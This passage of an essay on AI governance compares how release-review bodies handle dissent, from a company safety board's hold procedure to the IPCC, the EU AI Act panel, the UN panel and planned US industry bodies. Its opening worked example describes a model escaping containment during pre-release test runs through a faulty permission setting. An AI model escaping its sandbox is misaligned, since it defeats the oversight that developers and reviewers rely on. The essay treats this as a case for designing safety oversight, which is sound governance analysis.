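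The company must answer each item in writing by day 8. Its engineers trace both escapes to a faulty permission setting and fix it. An outside tester then starts the 300 runs, and the model escapes once by a different route. On the third item, the company writes that its cutoff system works, but it doesn't run the drill.

The hold expires on day 10 unless four members renew it. Because of the new escape, two members who had voted for release side with the objectors, and the board renews the hold for ten more days by four votes to three. If the objectors had persuaded nobody, the board would have voted on the release that day.

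By day 20 the engineers have closed the second route, and the model has completed 300 new runs without an escape. The board votes five to two for release. The objectors point out that the company still hasn't run the drill and send the question to an outside reviewer, who has five business days to answer. The reviewer agrees with them. The company runs the drill and cuts off access in 40 minutes. On day 25 the board approves the release six to one, and the remaining objector publishes a short dissent. Nobody can reopen the decision without significant new evidence.

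The release came about five weeks late. If an unsafe release would have done 50 times as much harm as that delay, the procedure was worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of an unsafe release by more than 2 percentage points. Without support from colleagues or the reviewer, the two objectors could have delayed the release by at most 15 business days, ten for the hold and five for the review.

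Either side could abuse this procedure:

| Step | How the company could abuse it | How an obstructive member could abuse it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ballot | Call the vote before anyone has read the logs | Stay away to prevent a quorum | Give members the logs a week earlier; name alternates |
| Two-member hold | Threaten an objector's job or seat | Impose a hold on every release | Protect members from removal over their votes; require a third signature after several holds that turned up nothing |
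| List of evidence | Argue about the wording until time runs out | Demand proof that nothing can go wrong, or keep adding items | Have the outside reviewer settle disputes within a day; close the list unless new evidence appears |
| Written answers | Send hundreds of pages that avoid the question, or run only easy tests | Call every answer inadequate | Require a one-page answer with the data attached; let an outside tester choose the runs; have the board vote on each disputed answer |
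| Renewal | Withhold answers until the hold expires | Offer to end the hold in return for an unrelated favor | Stop the clock while an answer is overdue; limit renewal to items on the list |
| Escalation | Pick a reviewer who always agrees with management | Appeal every lost vote | Have an outsider appoint the reviewer; allow one appeal, on a listed item that the company hasn't answered |

If the reviewer misses the deadline, the board's vote should stand, because otherwise the objectors could block any release by appealing to someone too busy to reply. This rule gives the company some reason to hope for a slow reviewer, so the reviewer needs a deputy and a budget that management can't cut.

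The hold in this example is weaker than the two-member hold recommended earlier for small boards, which stops a release until one of the objectors changes their mind. Four of the seven members can release the model once the hold and any appeal are over. A company that thinks releasing an unsafe model would be dozens of times as harmful as holding a safe one should require six votes at the final ballot, so that two members can still stop the release. If the release gets too few votes, the charter should treat the result as a decision to hold the model, with reasons given, and let the company apply again when it has new evidence.

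## Review bodies that represent governments, companies and the public

Multi-stakeholder bodies need different rules for handling disagreement than a company's safety board does, because many of their members are delegates from organizations such as foreign ministries and trade associations. These delegates often can't change their position during a meeting the way a safety board member can, because someone outside the room has told them how to vote.

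### Experts and representatives

Experts sit on a review body because of what they know and should say what they believe, while representatives sit on it to speak for a constituency that can usually replace them. If 30 of 40 virologists think that a model could help someone make a pathogen, that is evidence that it could. If 30 of 40 governments vote that it could, we mainly learn what those governments are willing to accept, which may be more useful to know if they have to enforce the result.

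Instructions also limit what a discussion can achieve. People in the hidden-profile experiments could change their votes as soon as they heard a new fact, but a delegate under instructions has to report the fact to a ministry or employer and wait for an answer.

Representatives often vote in blocs, which wastes some of what they know. Suppose 35 delegates settle a yes-or-no question by majority, and each would be right 70% of the time if they judged alone. By Condorcet's formula, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. If the delegates instead follow five bloc leaders with seven votes each, the majority is right only when at least three of the leaders are, which happens 84% of the time. Blocs do make bargaining easier, since five people can strike a deal faster than 35.

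A group represented on the body may also benefit when the body fails to decide. Suppose a committee is drafting a safety test that would cost a company $10 million a month once it took effect. Each month that argument delays the test saves the company $10 million, so it can afford to send engineers to meetings for years, while the people the test would protect might be represented by one volunteer.

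### Three meanings of consensus

Bodies of representatives often promise to decide by consensus, but they mean different things by it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN's members, has the most demanding review of this kind. Scientists write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, while the scientists check that each change is consistent with the full report. The IPCC's procedures tell delegates to make every effort to agree. If they can't, a government can have scientific objections recorded in the document itself and policy objections in the record of the meeting.

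Formally, a lone objector can have the objection noted but can't veto the summary. Still, a chair who wants every government behind the summary will keep negotiating, which gives the objector considerable power over the wording. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from a summary. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Such concessions give the IPCC a summary that governments can't easily disown, because their own delegates approved each sentence.

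Governments can also delay the work before drafting begins. Since 2024 they have repeatedly failed to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's next reports, partly because some resisted dates that would have had the reports ready for a UN review of climate action in 2028.

Standards bodies define consensus more loosely. For the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), it means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantive issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leadership usually judges which interests are important and when opposition counts as sustained, so an objection may count when a large manufacturer raises it but not when a small consumer group does. ISO also holds a ballot on each draft standard, and the draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative.

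A third approach is to seek agreement for a fixed time and then vote, usually with a supermajority.

| Meaning of consensus | How many of 40 members can stop a text | What an outvoted member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval, as in the IPCC | One, for as long as the chair keeps negotiating | A record of the differing view |
| No sustained opposition, as in standards bodies | No fixed number; 11 in an ISO ballot if everyone votes | An attempt to reconcile the objection before the ballot |
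| A two-thirds vote if agreement fails | 14 | Whatever the charter grants, such as a footnote |

Line-by-line approval can work for a report that governments will rely on for years, but it would work badly for deciding whether to release a model next month, because any government that preferred the default outcome could get it by prolonging the discussion.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act puts experts and representatives in separate bodies. Each member state has a representative on the AI Board, interest groups sit in the advisory forum, and only independent experts sit on the scientific panel. The European Commission selects these experts for their scientific or technical expertise, after consulting the Board on how many the panel needs. They must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, publish a declaration of interests, and neither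 seek nor take instructions from anyone.

The panel's main power is to send a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", to the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the Act's category for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

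The Act doesn't set the majority the panel needs to issue an alert and leaves the procedure to a separate Commission regulation. It doesn't require an alert to include the minority's reasons, though the panel may attach any information it considers relevant. No split within the panel over an alert has become public.

The case for a low threshold is stronger here than on a release board, because an unnecessary alert only takes up some of the Commission's time and creates some paperwork for the company. If missing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as a needless inquiry, the panel should send an alert whenever it puts the chance of danger above 1%. A majority rule works badly with such a low threshold. If five virologists on a panel of sixty see a biological risk that the other members aren't qualified to assess, they would have to persuade dozens of colleagues before the AI Office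 received a formal warning. A better rule would let a small group with relevant expertise send an alert, with the other members' doubts attached.

### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They write a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments choose the members but don't approve the report, and the founding resolution largely leaves the panel to settle its own disagreements.

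Governments therefore argued over whether the panel should exist and who should sit on it. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the independent experts who write it, and about 30 countries nominate advisers who comment on drafts. The writers have full discretion over the content, so an adviser can object but can't block a sentence. Where researchers disagree, the writers describe the disagreement instead of voting on it. The interim edition of May 2024 also carried a note from Ireland's nominee, who thought its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.

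The American government commented on drafts of the second full report but declined to back it when it appeared in February 2026. Withdrawing support, like resigning from a board, is a poor form of dissent. America's refusal doesn't show which findings, if any, its officials dispute, whereas the Irish note made a specific criticism that readers could check against the text.

### Two-thirds approval with dissenting footnotes

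*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for a group at the University of Oxford before the General Assembly settled on the panel's design, proposed an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to industry or government, overseen by an advisory council of 40 member states. This structure was meant to give governments some say over the panel's report without letting any one of them block it.

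The experts would write the yearly report by consensus, with a norm of including every credible position. Any state on the council could then add a dissenting footnote on its own, but changing the experts' words would require two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to reservations, which let a state join a treaty while objecting to particular paragraphs. They accept that the voting rule departs from the IPCC's, but argue that a report on such a fast-moving subject has to come out every year.

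Under this rule, a government that dislikes a finding has to build a coalition of 27 to remove it, whereas under line-by-line approval the finding's supporters have to persuade that government to accept it. A government that can't build the coalition still gets its objection printed next to the sentence it disputes.

A weak point in the proposal is the final vote, in which the council would also have to approve the report as a whole, by two-thirds if it couldn't reach consensus. Fourteen states that had failed to change a paragraph could therefore threaten to block the entire report. The proposal makes the experts' text "the default for adoption", which suggests that the text would stand if an amendment failed, but it doesn't specify what happens if the whole report falls short of 27 votes. A charter could close this gap by requiring the experts' version to be published automatically after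 a set date. The proposal already provides some protection, because the working groups beneath the expert committee would publish preliminary drafts without waiting for the council.

Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council too, without a vote on the report. Either council could add a dissenting footnote, but only if its members were unanimous. A single company could therefore stop its industry from recording a dissent, whereas a single government could record one alone. Requiring unanimity limits the number of corporate complaints in the report, but it also prevents a small developer from recording its disagreement with the large ones. Letting any three members sign a footnote would be a fair compromise.

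The General Assembly chose a single panel of individuals instead, so nobody has tried this system. The system's expert members would also have faced a version of the judicial trilemma, because the council of governments that read their work would have approved their appointments to the committee, and their two-year terms were renewable.

### America's unpublished review framework

The US government reviews models much faster than an international panel could, but hardly anyone knows how it conducts those reviews. The voluntary review set up by the June 2026 executive order gives agencies up to 30 days with a model before its release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Officials have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

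Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By early September the advocacy group Protect Democracy had requested the records and sued (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government responded with 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

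There are good reasons to keep some of a review body's work secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) points out that testing a leading model may produce findings that are sensitive for national security. Any body with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for spies. These are reasons to protect test results and the models themselves, but they don't justify hiding which agencies take part, who decides when those agencies disagree, or how many models they have reviewed.

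Secrecy matters even though the review is voluntary. If an official asks a company to wait, the company may comply because it worries about its government contracts. Without a written rule, neither the company nor an official who thinks the request is mistaken can show that anyone has overstepped. A reviewer who thinks a dangerous model is getting through review has the same problem. The whistleblower effect depends on a standard that outsiders can read. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made the related point that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions.

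The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a separate task force, may change the arrangement. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, which didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and similar problems.

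### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the companies under review want to write common standards themselves. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which regulates them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to deploy a model in the United States.

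The Trump administration was considering a similar regulator that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

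Reports agree that the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) adds that the planners hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now does. They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive.

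Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a plan for seats, votes or dissents in their proposed Standards Authority. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that no one has set out its enforcement powers.

Without government oversight, the Authority would lack the feature of the FINRA model that matters most to dissenters, the ability to take a lost argument to a regulator. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions. The law also generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they can't easily escape a ruling by resigning, whereas an AI company that disliked one of the Authority's rulings could leave.

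The founders' voting rule would also matter a lot. If all three had to agree, each could veto any standard that its own models failed. If two were enough, they could adopt a test that suited them and burdened the third, which might then leave. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) aptly takes its title from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. This worked because he couldn't untie himself.

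The industry isn't united behind the plan. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

### The accord on auditors and board reviews

Meta did sign a looser agreement. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord with four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor should assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

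The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In October, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were put in charge of a working group on the accord.

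In early December, the companies agreed on a schedule. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

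Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will check. The Authority that might certify auditors doesn't exist yet, so each company will choose its first auditor without any common test of competence or independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the good question of who audits the auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation rule.

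| Arrangement | Seats | Votes | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review framework | Government agencies; full list unpublished | No public rule; no authority to block a launch | No public procedure |
| Super Intelligence Force | A chair and three vice chairs, all officials | No public rule | None known |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undisclosed; three companies are planning it | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
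| Auditors and board committees under the accord | Each company chooses its own | Each company's own rules | No known duty to publish |

The accord could still help a dissenter inside a company. An engineer whose manager dismissed a warning could take it to the auditor, who reports to directors. For OpenAI, which already has a safety committee, the auditor may be the more valuable addition, because part-time directors need someone other than management to check the evidence. But the accord's four steps don't settle what happens if an auditor thinks the controls have failed and the committee disagrees. A company could address this in its contract with the auditor by requiring the committee to answer each finding in writing before the next release.

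### Industry seats

People who want companies to hold seats argue mainly that companies know the most about their models and are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Trump made the first argument when he told reporters that the models are complex and very hard for an outsider to get into. The Council on Foreign Relations article is critical of industry funding, but it also states that few people can test frontier models well and that they increasingly work for private companies.

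A review body with industry members risks capture, meaning that it starts to serve the companies it oversees. FINRA guards against this by requiring its public governors to outnumber those from industry, but a bare majority protects less than it seems to. Suppose a board has five industry members and six public ones, and decides by simple majority. If the industry members vote together, they need only one public vote to win. If each public member has an independent 20% chance of siding with industry on a given question, industry wins 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). With three industry members and eight public ones, industry needs three public votes and wins about 20% of the time.

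The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public representatives acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result. If one public member of the eleven-seat board came to depend on industry for consulting work, industry would win every vote on which it was united. Similarly, one Democrat siding with three Republicans was enough to change the Federal Election Commission's decisions. A charter that allocates seats among groups should therefore also ban public members from taking industry money during their terms and for some years afterwards.

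Companies don't always vote together, as the split over the Standards Authority shows. They compete, so one may be glad to expose another's shortcuts. Capture can also make rules too strict. Large developers may support expensive tests that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. A public member who objects to a new safety requirement could then be the one defending the public.

Companies that fund a review body can influence it even if they have no seats on it. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested", and that industry pay for shared testing equipment. This seems sensible, but it isn't clear who the neutral funders would be, since a government that wants its companies to win an AI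 race isn't neutral either.

### Public seats and government reviewers

Public seats can bring legitimacy because they give the people who bear the risks a representative. Owono (2026), in *The AI Governance Momentum*, argues for an accountability mechanism that includes many groups and is relevant worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that allied governments will hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body, and that the public won't trust one that ignores concerns such as jobs and privacy.

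A public member without access to the model has little to contribute at a release meeting. Companies now decide release by release whether to give outside evaluators access, and they do so under confidentiality agreements. A representative of patients or workers may also lack the training to read a test log. In both cases the review body will tend to accept the company's account, even if public members hold most of the votes. Public members need their own technical staff and a right to see the same evidence as everyone else on the body.

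Some critics think no arrangement of seats will be enough. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies. If a company had to pay for the harm its model did, its representatives on the review body would have more reason to listen to a warning, because a written dissent they had ignored could become evidence against them. That risk might also make them reluctant to let anyone put dissent in writing.

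The best compromise for a body that decides about releases is probably to let companies speak but not vote. Their engineers could present evidence, answer questions and publish objections, much as the industry council could in the Oxford proposal. Independent experts would vote on whether a model is safe enough. Representatives of the public and of governments would have more say over how much risk is acceptable, since that question has no technical answer. Companies would be less committed to the results than if they had voted, so a law or a binding contract needs to enforce this arrangement.

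Government reviewers could join such a system without slowing it down. Thirty days is enough for a review if the agencies know in advance who decides when they disagree. They could keep the test results classified but publish, within a week of each decision, the outcome, which agencies took part and whether any objected.
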